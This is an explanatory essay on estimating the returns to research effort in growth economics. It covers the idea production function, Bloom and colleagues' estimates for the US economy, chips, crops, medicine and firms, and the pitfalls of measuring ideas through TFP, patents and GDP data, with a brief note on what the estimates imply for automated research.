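# Estimating the returns to research effort across the economy, and what the estimates imply for automated research

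## What has to be estimated, and why growth forecasts depend on it

An idea production function is an equation for how fast an economy finds new ideas, given the research people are doing and the ideas they already have. Growth economists use it to explain why incomes keep rising. Income per person in the United States rose from about $1,800 in 1850 to about $33,000 in the early 2000s, according to *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004), and economists since the 1950s have attributed much of that rise to technological change. The values of the equation's few parameters determine whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate, and whether growth would keep accelerating if machines did the research. Economists disagree about those values and have little data to settle them.

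### Ideas, and the usual way to measure them

A truck or an hour of a surgeon's time is a rival good, because only one person can use it at a time. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use the same one at once. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 a year, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also doubled the design hours and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input would have tripled the total storage it produced.

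Economists call this increasing returns to scale. As a result, income per person depends on the number of machines per person and the total number of ideas. Jones (2021) illustrates this with a spreadsheet program in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the program once.

Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they usually use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%. If capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds, capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for about 0.67. The remaining 1.33 points are TFP growth. TFP also reflects things other than ideas. Jones's 2021 model splits it into the stock of ideas and a term for misallocation, meaning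 workers and capital in the wrong jobs or firms. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) add in *Estimating Idea Production* that TFP is a latent variable, so its value depends on the growth model an economist uses to extract it. Treating TFP as the stock of ideas is therefore a simplification, but it is good enough for setting up the equation.

### The equation and its parameters

The standard form is

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·I^λ

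where A is the stock of ideas, I is research effort (the number of researchers, say, or R&D spending divided by researchers' wages) and dA/dt is the flow of new ideas. The parameters are easiest to see in a toy economy with a stock of 100 ideas and 1,000 researchers, who between them find 2 new ideas a year. Its stock of ideas is growing at 2%.

θ sets the scale. Double it, and the same researchers with the same knowledge find 4 ideas a year. Its value depends on the units, since counting researchers in thousands changes θ without changing anything about the economy, and it drops out of the long-run growth rate altogether.

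λ is the return to simultaneous effort. Suppose the economy doubles its researchers to 2,000 overnight. With λ = 1 they find 4 ideas a year. With λ = 0.5 they find only about 2.8, because the flow rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. The reason to expect λ below 1 is duplication: several teams race for the same patent, and only one of them adds anything. Economists call this stepping on toes.

φ is the knowledge-returns parameter. Keep the researchers at 1,000 and let the stock of ideas double to 200. With φ = 0.5 the flow rises to about 2.8 ideas a year, with φ = 0 it stays at 2, and with φ = −2 it drops to 0.5. A positive φ means that past discoveries make researchers more productive, the "standing on shoulders" effect. For a negative φ Jones's 2004 chapter offers the picture of a fishing pond with only 100 fish in it, where each catch makes the next one harder; hence "fishing out". Both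 effects can operate at once. φ is the net result, so a value near zero could mean that past ideas have little influence on research or that two strong influences happen to cancel.

Dividing the equation by A turns it into an equation for the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ, with β = 1 − φ

β measures how quickly percentage growth gets harder as the stock of ideas rises. In the toy economy with φ = 0.5, β is also 0.5. Once the stock has doubled to 200, the 1,000 researchers find 2.8 ideas a year, and 2.8 on a base of 200 is growth of 1.4%, down from 2%.

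### From Romer to Jones

Romer's version was dA/dt = δ·H_A·A, where H_A is the human capital (roughly, years of education and training) used in research. This is the general equation with φ = 1 and λ = 1. Romer justified it by comparing an engineer working today with one who had the same schooling but worked a hundred years ago. Today's engineer gets more done because many design problems have been solved since then. With φ = 1, a researcher's productivity is proportional to the stock of ideas, so A cancels out of the growth rate, which is δ·H_A. Constant research effort therefore produces constant percentage growth indefinitely, and doubling the effort permanently doubles the growth rate.

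Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth in the model was "more like an assumption than a result", and that the theory could not resolve the empirical question of whether research opportunities were petering out. Romer chose φ = 1 because it simplified the algebra and because nothing in recent history then suggested that opportunities were petering out.

With φ = 1, a rising number of researchers should keep raising the growth rate. Research effort has grown, but Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found this "scale effects" prediction inconsistent with the record of the industrialised economies. Jones therefore modified the Romer model so that φ can fall below 1. In models of this class, called semi-endogenous growth models, growth still comes from people doing research, but lasting growth needs research effort that keeps growing.

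With constant research effort, the stock of ideas grows at a steady percentage rate if φ = 1 and at a declining rate if φ is less than 1. Growth that starts at 2% a year stays at 2% if φ = 1, but after a century it has fallen to 1% if φ = 0.5 and to about 0.3% if φ = −2. The stock of ideas keeps rising in all three cases.

### The long-run growth rate

On a balanced growth path every quantity grows at a constant rate. The long-run growth of A follows from that condition in a few steps. Write g_A for the growth rate of A and n for the growth rate of research effort. The growth-rate equation has g_A on the left and θ·A^(−β)·I^λ on the right, so if g_A is constant the right-hand side must be constant too. The term A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β·g_A, while I^λ grows at the rate λ·n. The two must cancel: β·g_A = λ·n. Therefore

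g_A = λ·n/β = λ·n/(1 − φ)

The path is stable as long as φ is below 1. If A grows faster than its rate on this path for a while, A^(−β) shrinks faster than I^λ grows, and the growth rate of A falls back down.

Neither θ nor the share of the population in research appears in the formula. A country that moves more of its people into research ends up with a higher level of technology, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. Since the share of people in research cannot exceed one, research effort cannot grow faster than population in the long run if the average researcher's abilities stay the same. William Nordhaus had already derived the link between population growth and income growth in 1969, and called it a "peculiar result".

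Growth forecasts are extremely sensitive to φ. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, work an example with population growth of 1% a year and λ = 1. If φ = −2, income per person grows by 1%/3, or 0.33% a year. If φ = 0.5, it grows by 1%/0.5, or 2% a year. If two economies differed only in this way, the ratio of their incomes would double every 42 years. The values in earlier papers range more widely. Ekerdt and Wu list −19, one of three values that Jones considered in 2002, and 0.88, which Michael Peters estimated from the resettlement of expelled Germans after the Second World War. With the same population growth and λ, those values give growth of 0.05% and 8.3% a year. Neither is a believable forecast, which suggests that the value of φ is far from settled.

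The formula gives an economy's long-run growth rate, which can be far from its current one. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, and Jones's 2021 paper attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth. Rising education contributed 0.5 points, a growing share of people in research 0.7, better allocation of talent 0.3, and a larger share of the population in work 0.2. These other four sources can't keep rising forever, and when they stop, growth will fall to about 0.3% a year. The calculation is rough, as Jones acknowledges, and assumes that a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises income per person by a third of 1%.

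β also governs how long the slowdown takes. Jones considers an economy that is growing at 2% a year and heading for 1%, with a constant share of its people in research. With β = 3 it gets halfway there in 14 years. With β = 0.2 that takes 203 years. So two economists could agree on where growth will end up and still disagree completely about the next half century.

If the number of researchers falls, as it eventually must in a shrinking population with a fixed share of people in research, the stock of ideas rises towards a ceiling, as Jones (2023) shows in the slides *How I Work and Other Random Points*. If technology is growing at 1% a year when research effort starts to fall by 1% a year, the ceiling is about 1.59 times the starting level with β = 3 and 2.25 times with β = 0.5. Even in Romer's case, β = 0, there is a ceiling, at about 2.7 times the starting level.

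### Two meanings of "harder to find"

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is largely why the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" is now common well outside economics. People use the phrase for two claims. One is that constant *percentage* growth takes more and more research effort, which is true whenever φ is below 1. The other is that each new idea takes more research than the one before, which is true only when φ is below 0.

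The toy economy shows the gap between them. It began with 100 ideas and 1,000 researchers, who produced 2 new ideas a year, so each new idea took 500 researcher-years. The table shows the economy after its stock of ideas has doubled to 200, with λ = 1.

| φ | New ideas a year from 1,000 researchers | Researcher-years per idea | Growth rate with 1,000 researchers | Researchers needed for 2% growth |
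|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 250 | 2% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 354 | 1.4% | 1,414 |
| 0 | 2 | 500 | 1% | 2,000 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.25% | 8,000 |

When φ = 0.5, doubling the stock of ideas from 100 to 200 reduces the research needed for each new idea from 500 researcher-years to 354. But 2% growth now requires 4 new ideas instead of 2, so the economy needs 41% more researchers to keep growing at that rate. When φ = −2, each new idea takes more research than before, and the number of researchers has to grow eightfold.

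Part of the confusion comes from different definitions of an idea. In Romer's model, an idea is a new design. In quality-ladder models, an idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so each one adds more in absolute terms as productivity grows. Under this second definition, which Bloom and colleagues use, each idea takes more research effort than the last when φ = 0.5.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on that research, accepts that ideas are becoming harder to find in the specification the economists adopt, but questions why that specification should be the benchmark. The best answer to this reasonable question is that Romer's model and its successors predict steady percentage growth from steady research effort, so a test of them has to look at percentage growth. That answer doesn't support the stronger claim that science itself is running out of discoveries.

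On the evidence in Jones's 2021 paper, β is about 3 for the US economy as a whole, so φ is about −2 and both claims hold: steady growth needs rising research effort, and each unit of progress takes more research than the last. Only the first claim holds for the density of computer chips, where β is about 0.2 and φ is about 0.8. Keeping up the percentage pace in chip density took far more research, although each fixed increment got easier. But the figure for the whole economy assumes λ = 1. The growth rates behind it determine only the ratio of λ to β, which is about a third. If λ were itself a third, β would be 1 and φ would be 0. Growth needs rising effort for any positive λ, but whether each unit of progress takes more research than the last depends on how much researchers get in one another's way.

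Neither claim implies that growth must stop. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this is not enough to cause stagnation. The balanced-growth formula supports this, since g_A is positive for any φ below 1 as long as research effort keeps growing. A lower φ means that research effort must grow faster to sustain the same g_A.

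### The ratio r, and a key to the letters

Long-run growth depends on λ and β only through their ratio, r = λ/β, which is called the returns to research effort. The balanced-growth formula becomes g_A = r·n. In Ekerdt and Wu's example, r is one third when φ = −2 and 2 when φ = 0.5. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep growth constant. That factor is 8 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second.

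Machines that do research can be accumulated, because people can build more of them out of output. Better technology raises output, which can be used to build more of these machines, and their research improves technology again. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call this loop a flywheel. The larger r is, the more each round of the loop adds to the next, and if r is above a certain threshold, growth keeps accelerating.

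The original papers use other letters for these quantities, but A is the stock of ideas in all the papers below.

| Quantity | Equation above | Romer | Jones 2004 | Jones 2021 | Ekerdt and Wu | Erdil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | I | H_A | L_A or H_A | R | Z_R | I |
| Scale constant | θ | δ | ν | set to 1 | set to 1 | θ |
| Knowledge returns | φ | 1 | φ | 1 − β | φ | 1 − β |
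| Diminishing returns | β | 0 | 1 − φ | β | 1 − φ | β |
| Returns to simultaneous effort | λ | 1 | λ | λ | 1 | λ |
| Returns to research effort | r | undefined | λ/(1 − φ) | λ/β | 1/(1 − φ) | r |

Most of the mistakes come from misreading two symbols, γ and β. Jones often reports γ, which in the 2021 paper is r multiplied by σ, where σ is the percentage rise in output from 1% more ideas, so γ equals r only when σ is 1. In Jones and Tonetti, β is the share of tasks that machines perform, not a measure of diminishing returns.

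## Making the basic estimate from growth rates

The simplest way to estimate β needs only two time series, one for technological progress and one for research effort. Bloom and colleagues applied it to the US economy, computer chips, farm crops, medicine and two samples of firms. In a form of growth accounting for ideas, they divide the growth rate of A by research effort to get research productivity. In Romer's model, research productivity is constant over time. If it falls instead, β is above zero, and the speed of the fall gives its value.

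### From research spending to research effort

The output series depends on the case: TFP for a whole economy, transistors per chip for semiconductors, bushels per acre for corn. The input series takes more work, because most research records show spending rather than the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues divide each year's spending by the average income that year of American men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of such graduates the budget could have hired. A laboratory that spends $10 million when graduates earn $50,000 has a research effort of 200. If its budget and the wage both double, its effort is still 200. Some of the money goes on equipment and materials, but the calculation converts all of it into people.

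Correcting research spending for general inflation alone would bias the test. Suppose new ideas arrive in proportion to the goods spent on research, so that dA/dt = α·R, where R is inflation-adjusted spending and α is a constant. With a fixed population and a fixed share of output going to research, R rises in proportion to A, and A grows at a constant rate indefinitely. Research productivity should count as constant in this economy. But the growth rate of A divided by R is α/A, which falls as A rises, so the test would wrongly show ideas getting harder to find. Wages also rise with A, so dividing spending by the wage removes the false decline.

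Wages also partly adjust for ability. If an expanding field has to hire less talented people, it pays them less, so they add less to measured effort.

With λ set to 1, research productivity is θ·A^(−β), which falls at the rate β·g_A. Therefore

β = (yearly rate of decline in research productivity) / (yearly growth rate of A)

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for convenience and give several reasons for doing so. The wage adjustment already covers part of what a λ below 1 would capture, duplication may matter less when effort expands gradually than when it doubles overnight, and economists haven't agreed on another value. A lower λ would also shrink the measured decline without reversing it. In their 2018 slides, they add that λ doesn't affect one way of stating the result, which is how often research effort has to double to keep growth constant.

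### The US economy since the 1930s

For the whole economy, the measure of research output is average TFP growth in each decade. The figures since 1950 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and cover private business. Those for the 1930s and 1940s come from the economist Robert Gordon. The measure of research input is investment in intellectual property products, a national accounts category that is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films.

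Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by a factor of 1.8. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. The rise in effort explains most of that fall, and few economists dispute that research has expanded greatly without growth speeding up.

TFP grew by about 1.65% a year over the period, so β is 5.1/1.65, or about 3.1. (The 2017 draft had a slightly faster decline and a β of 3.4, which later writers sometimes quote.) With β at 3.1, every doubling of TFP multiplies the number of researchers needed for a given growth rate by 2^3.1, or about 8.6.

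The wage series is a weak point because the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. Graduate pay would then rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant quality, and the calculation would overstate the growth of effort. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the estimate with wages growing one percentage point a year faster and got a β of 2.5. Using GDP per person instead of the wage gave 2.6. Both are noticeably lower than 3.1 but far above Romer's value of zero.

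If λ were 3/4, effective research effort would grow by 3.2% a year instead of 4.3%, research productivity would fall by about 4% a year, and β would be about 2.4. The ratio r = λ/β would fall only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31.

The aggregate figures may have a flaw that no choice of deflator fixes. Several economists argued in the late 1990s that a growing economy adds products as well as researchers. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product gets the same research effort as before and improves at the same rate. Research productivity could then be constant for every product even as it falls sharply in the aggregate figures. Bloom and colleagues therefore went on to study single products.

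### Computer chips

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measure research effort by adding up the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also do a lot of research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues count only part of each conglomerate's R&D, in proportion to the share of its patents that are in semiconductors.

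Measured this way, research effort rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate of chip density is assumed to be constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. With A growing at 35% a year, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

The estimated rise in research effort depends on which firms' research is counted. A stricter use of the patent shares, which also discounts research at firms like Intel, lowers the factor to 8. A broader measure that gives conglomerates less weight raises it to 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but this mostly reflects Intel's small size in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's R&D, and using it would badly overstate the decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues also measure output by the semiconductor industry's TFP instead of transistor counts, and find that research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13 from 1975 to 2011.

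### Crops and medicine

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled in the United States between 1960 and 2015. For each crop, Bloom and colleagues smooth the yields to remove the effects of bad weather and pests, and use yield growth over the following five years as the output. They measure effort as public and private research spending on that crop. They use two versions of this measure, one covering only research on the seeds (cross-breeding and genetic modification) and one that also includes research on herbicides and pesticides.

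Corn shows the largest decline. Seed research grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and its productivity fell by a factor of 52. On the broader measure, which includes crop protection, effort grew only 5.3-fold and productivity fell by a factor of 12. Soybeans and wheat show smaller declines on both measures. Cotton is an exception on the broader measure. Its research effort grew 1.7-fold, but yield growth sped up and research productivity rose by 1.3% a year. The two measures differ widely for every crop, so the β for any single crop is a rough figure.

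For medicine, the authors used two kinds of output. The first is the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Research effort, measured from the drug industry's survey of its R&D, rose 14.8-fold between 1970 and 2015, according to the 2018 slides. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but approvals then recovered, and by 2015 it was down by a factor of 4.9. The main objection to this measure is that it counts minor and major drugs equally.

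The second output is years of life saved, calculated from falling death rates. No good series exists for spending on each disease, so the measure of effort is the number of scientific publications on that disease. A separate measure counts only the publications that report clinical trials.

| Disease | Period | Effort: all publications | Productivity fell by a factor of | Effort: clinical trials | Productivity fell by a factor of |
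|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | 1.2 | up 14.1-fold | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | up 5.9-fold | 8.2 | up 16.3-fold | 22.6 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 5.1-fold | 5.3 | up 24.2-fold | 25.3 |

For cancer as a whole, the size of the decline depends almost entirely on which of the two counts is used. Publications are also a doubtful measure of effort, since each scientist may have come to publish more. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, but the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each clinical trial then fell from more than 8 in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006.

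The medical cases have no β because their output is a number of drugs or years of life, not a percentage growth rate. Bloom and colleagues chose this measure because life expectancy has risen in a straight line, by about 1.8 years a decade in the United States since 1950. This makes the finding stronger in one respect, because each additional drug or year of life took more research than the one before, whereas a fall in percentage growth per researcher shows only that φ is below 1.

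### Two samples of firms

Chips, corn and cancer may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded American companies, using Compustat data from 1980 to 2015. They measured a firm's research effort as its R&D spending divided by the graduate wage, and its output as growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over a decade. They used sales growth as a measure of ideas because a firm with a better product or process usually expands, while competition for workers keeps its sales per worker close to those of other firms.

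Among the 469 firms with usable sales data in three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2, or 11.1% a year. Research productivity rose in only 12% of these firms, and in about 4% it changed by less than 1% a year in either direction.

The sample excludes any decade in which a firm shrank, because negative research productivity makes no sense in the paper's framework. Including such firms and setting their growth to 1% a year increased the sample to 986 and reduced the factor only to 7.9. A harder problem is that companies tend to grow fastest when they are young, so some of the decline may come from firms getting older rather than ideas getting scarcer.

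The second sample, from the US Census Bureau, covers manufacturers and includes small and unlisted firms. It has about 1,300 firms, with sales figures at ten-year intervals from 1982 to 2012. Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity in this sample fell by a factor of 2.2 per decade, or 7.8% a year. The census also counts the scientists and engineers each firm employs, so the researchers could measure effort by headcount instead of dividing spending by a wage. By that measure, research productivity fell 6.0% a year. Economists have since disputed the firm-level results, and *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds sharply rising returns to R&D in US manufacturing.

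### Why β is so small for chips

The table lists the cases where output is measured as a percentage growth rate. Where a crop has two figures, the first is for seed research alone and the second includes crop protection. The figures for semiconductor TFP and for agriculture as a whole come from the online appendix, which uses faster wage growth. This lowers the figures by one percentage point, which the table adds back.

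| Case | Period | Change in research productivity, % a year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 1930–2015 | −5.1 | 3.1 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Semiconductor industry, TFP | 1975–2011 | −5.6 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Agriculture, TFP, US research | 1970–2007 | −3.7 | 2.2 |
| Agriculture, TFP, global research | 1980–2010 | −5.5 | 3.3 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9 / −6.2 | 7.2 / 4.5 |
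| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3 / −4.4 | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4 / +1.3 | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1 / −3.3 | 6.8 / 3.7 |
| Listed firms, sales | 3 decades | −11.1 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, market value | 3 decades | −9.2 | 0.9 |
| Listed firms, employment | 3 decades | −14.5 | 1.8 |
| Listed firms, sales per worker | 3 decades | −4.5 | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β for chips is about a fifteenth as large, because β measures the decline per unit of progress and chips made far more progress. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times, while research productivity halved just over four times. Each doubling therefore raised the research needed to keep up the pace by about 14%. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of TFP raised the research needed more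 than eightfold, but TFP doubled less than twice in seventy years.

The yearly decline in research productivity is, by itself, little evidence about diminishing returns, because when growth is steady, productivity has to fall exactly as fast as effort rises, whatever β is. It fell quickly in chips because firms expanded chip research quickly, and Bloom and colleagues suggest they did so because so many other industries wanted better chips. Companies were willing to pay for 18 times as much research because it still produced a doubling every two years.

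β depends on the unit of progress, so comparisons between rows need some care. Replacing transistor counts with their square root would halve measured growth and double β, without any change in the industry. The semiconductor TFP row shows a smaller effect of the same kind. Both semiconductor figures are still far below the 3.1 for the whole economy, so units alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

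A review essay for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes considerable consensus that steady percentage gains have tended to need rising research effort. If output statistics missed one percentage point of growth every year, the trend would be the same. Bloom and colleagues point out that for research productivity to be constant, the true growth rate would have to double every 10 to 15 years, as research effort does. Measurement errors that large are implausible, but much smaller ones would be enough to change the estimate of β.

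### The shortcut: dividing one growth rate by another

For forecasting long-run growth only r is needed, and there is an even quicker way to estimate it: divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort. For the United States from 1948 to 2014, with TFP growing by 1.41% a year and effort by 5.15%,

r = g_A/g_I = 1.41/5.15 = 0.27

The β of 3.1 from the longer period gives r = 1/3.1, or 0.32.

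The shortcut is exact on a balanced growth path, where it is just the formula g_A = r·n rearranged, with g_I in place of n. To see what happens elsewhere, take logarithms of the growth-rate equation and differentiate with respect to time:

(growth rate of g_A) = λ·g_I − β·g_A

On a balanced growth path the left-hand side is zero, so g_A/g_I = λ/β = r for any λ. Growth is steady on such a path, so research productivity falls at the rate g_I, and the β that Bloom and colleagues estimate is g_I/g_A. Their method therefore gives 1/r even if their assumption about λ is wrong.

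Off the path, the same equation rearranges to

g_A/g_I = r − (growth rate of g_A)/(β·g_I)

The shortcut overstates r when growth is slowing, because the last term is then negative, and understates it when growth is speeding up. In the US data since the 1930s, dividing TFP growth of 1.65% by effort growth of 4.3% gives 0.38, while allowing for the slowdown gives 0.32. So the postwar figure of 0.27 is lower because TFP grew more slowly and research effort faster in the data behind it, not because of the choice of method.

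The error can be much larger when the growth rate of research effort has recently changed. In an economy with λ = 1 and β = 3, r is 0.33. If research effort has been growing at 2% a year for a long time, A grows at 0.67% a year and the shortcut gives exactly the right r. If effort then starts growing at 6%, growth in A rises slowly to 2%. Averaging over the first 25 years after the change would give an estimate of 0.17 for r, about half the true value, and even 50 years of data would give only 0.22. If effort instead stops growing, A keeps rising for decades and the estimate of r becomes infinite.

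The method of Bloom and colleagues avoids this error if λ is 1, because it allows for changes in the growth rate. But it needs the growth rate at the start and end of the period, and TFP growth over a decade is noisy. The shortcut needs only the total rise in A and in effort.

Neither method tests whether research caused the growth. Suppose λ were zero, and TFP rose for some unrelated reason while a country grew richer and spent more on research each year. The true r would be zero, but the ratio of the two growth rates would still be positive. Erdil and colleagues call the ratio a naive method that gives rough estimates and propose likelihood methods to replace it.

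### The cases that were left out

Bloom and colleagues chose their cases based on the data available. They needed both a measure of progress and a record of the research that produced it, and the research record was much harder to find. The 2018 slides list five cases they dropped because they could not find a matching research series: the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, the price of light, the efficiency of solar panels and the price of sequencing a human genome.

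The price of light is an example of the problem. William Nordhaus had already compiled a long series for it, so data on output was available. But better electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and in a passage quoted by Erdil and colleagues, the authors say they did not know how to build a series covering all the relevant R&D. Counting only research on bulbs would have left out the generators, while counting all electrical research would have included much that had nothing to do with light.

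This way of choosing favours established fields with good records, such as American farming. The authors don't appear to have picked cases based on the results, since they reported cotton along with the rest. But the table omits genome sequencing, which became cheaper extremely fast and might have been a second example of a fast-improving technology with a small β. Because semiconductors are the only such technology in the table, we can't tell from these cases whether a β as low as 0.2 is rare.

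## Choosing a measure of new ideas

Every estimate of r depends on the series an economist uses to measure A. The candidates are patents, patents weighted by quality, the physical performance of a technology, and TFP. They differ in how many steps must succeed before a new idea raises the measure.

### Patents and physical performance

Patents are the obvious thing to count because each one describes a single invention and carries a date. *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators Strengthens Estimated Innovation–Productivity Relationships* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they vary widely in novelty and value. Some firms keep their inventions secret, while others patent marginal changes to protect products they already sell. A change in patent law can also change the count without any change in research. ITIF's *Innovation Doesn’t Equal Productivity, and Patents Don’t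 Always Represent Innovation* (2025) adds that a simple count gives a general-purpose technology the same weight as a minor improvement.

Even a perfect count of new ideas wouldn't determine β, which also depends on how much each idea raises productivity. Suppose the number of patents per researcher has been constant for decades, and λ = 1. If each patent adds a fixed amount to A, as a new design does in Romer's model, then φ = 0 and β = 1. If each patent instead raises A by a fixed percentage, then φ = 1 and β = 0. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) reports that US firms' patents per unit of R&D are rising, but that finding alone doesn't give a value for β.

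Economists try to correct for quality by weighting each patent by its later citations, the novelty of its text, or the rise in its owner's share price when it is granted. These weights separate major inventions from trivial ones, but they also change over time for reasons other than quality. The same invention is worth more dollars in a bigger market, and an old patent collects more citations if inventors file more patents after it.

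Physical measures such as transistors per chip don't depend on patent law or price indexes, but they are hard to convert into economic output. Doubling the density of chips doesn't double the output of the firms that use them, and a series on one technology doesn't include the arrival of another. TFP covers the whole economy and is already in units of output, but it also reflects many things other than ideas.

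### How the TFP residual moves

Hulten called TFP a "measure of our ignorance" in *Total Factor Productivity* (2000), because it is whatever remains after an economist has subtracted the inputs. For China between 1978 and 2004, Bosworth and Collins (2008), in *Accounting for Growth*, start with output growth of 9.3% a year and employment growth of 2.0%, so output per worker grew by 7.3%. They then use

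growth of A = growth of Y/L − α·(growth of K/L) − (1 − α)·(growth of H)

where Y/L is output per worker, K/L is capital per worker and α is capital's share of income, which they set at 0.40. H is an index of workers' education that rises by 7% for each extra year of schooling. Capital contributed 3.2 points and education 0.3. Allowing for rounding, that leaves TFP growth of 3.6% a year.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps their other figures. The last column uses the shortcut r = g_A/g_I, with research effort growing at a hypothetical 10% a year.

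| Assumption | TFP growth, % a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| A year of schooling adds 11.4%, not 7% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| Capital's share is 0.50, not 0.40 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| GDP grew by 6% a year, not 9.3% | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The 11.4% is Erdil's estimate, in *Is Chinese total factor productivity lower today than it was* (2023), of the return to schooling implicit in the Penn World Table, a widely used international database. Erdil considers it at least five times too high, because more capable people tend to stay in school longer and employers pay partly for the diploma itself. The database also counts all non-labour income, including farmland rent, as capital's share, and agriculture was around 40% of China's GDP in the 1970s. When Erdil dropped the education adjustment and made a crude correction for land, a Chinese TFP series that had been flat since 1970 rose 2.36-fold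 instead.

The GDP figures matter most, because each percentage point taken off GDP growth lowers TFP growth by a full point. They are the main reason published estimates of China's TFP growth after 1978 range from 3.6% a year to about zero. GDP grew 9.2% a year from 1978 to 2004 in the World Bank's figures, but only about 6% in the Penn World Table when Erdil compared them. Bosworth and Collins used mostly official data, but with a different price index for manufacturing because they worried the official one overstated growth.

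Earlier editions of the Penn World Table took their Chinese GDP figures from Harry Wu of Peking University, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy*. Wu estimated industrial output from physical quantities, such as tonnes of coal and metres of cloth. For services such as education and health care, Wu assumed no growth in output per worker, whereas the official figures imply 5–6% a year. In October 2025 the database switched to the official figures. This changed China's estimated TFP growth for 2009–2019 from negative to 2.3% a year, although the input figures barely changed. Robert Inklaar, who helps run the database, gave partly practical reasons for the switch, including that researchers stop using figures they can't trace, so the revision isn't much evidence that the higher number is right.

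Chinese TFP wouldn't measure Chinese ideas even if the GDP data were perfect. Bosworth and Collins warn that TFP also reflects government policy, political unrest and the weather. During those years China was also moving workers from farms into factories and opening up to foreign investment, both of which can raise TFP without any domestic research.

US data are less disputed, and the plausible range for r is much narrower. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) uses John Fernald's figures, which show US TFP growing by about 1.3% a year from 1947 to 2019 if gains in education are removed and 1.5% if they are left in. With research effort growing at 5.15% a year, r is 0.25 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. Adjusting for misallocation makes a similar difference. Jones attributes 0.3 percentage points of annual US growth to better allocation of talent, and subtracting them from TFP growth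 lowers the earlier estimate of r from 0.27 to about 0.22.

Price indexes can instead make TFP understate innovation. If statisticians miss an improvement in a product's quality, they overstate inflation and understate real output, so the improvement doesn't show up in TFP. Atalay and colleagues find a stronger link between innovation and productivity when industry price indexes adjust for quality.

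### Constant percentages or constant amounts

If a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount to the stock of ideas every year, research productivity still falls when measured as percentage growth in that stock per researcher, as in the toy economy with φ = 0. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper.

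Philippon argues that TFP grows by constant amounts. If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then, or 2.45% of its 1947 level. At that pace, TFP takes about forty years to double from its 1947 level, and its growth rate halves over the same period. The productivity slowdown therefore comes from expressing constant increases as percentages of a rising level. Income per person still grows by increasing amounts in this model, because higher TFP also leads to more capital per worker.

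A straight line and an exponential look similar over a few decades, so Philippon compared their forecasts. A straight line fitted to US TFP from 1947 to 1983 predicted TFP up to 2019 far better than an exponential, which overshot. In data on 23 countries going back to 1890, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30–60% larger than the linear model's. The yearly increments in TFP occasionally change in size. Philippon finds one such break in the US, around 1930, and two in earlier British data, in the late 1600s and around 1830.

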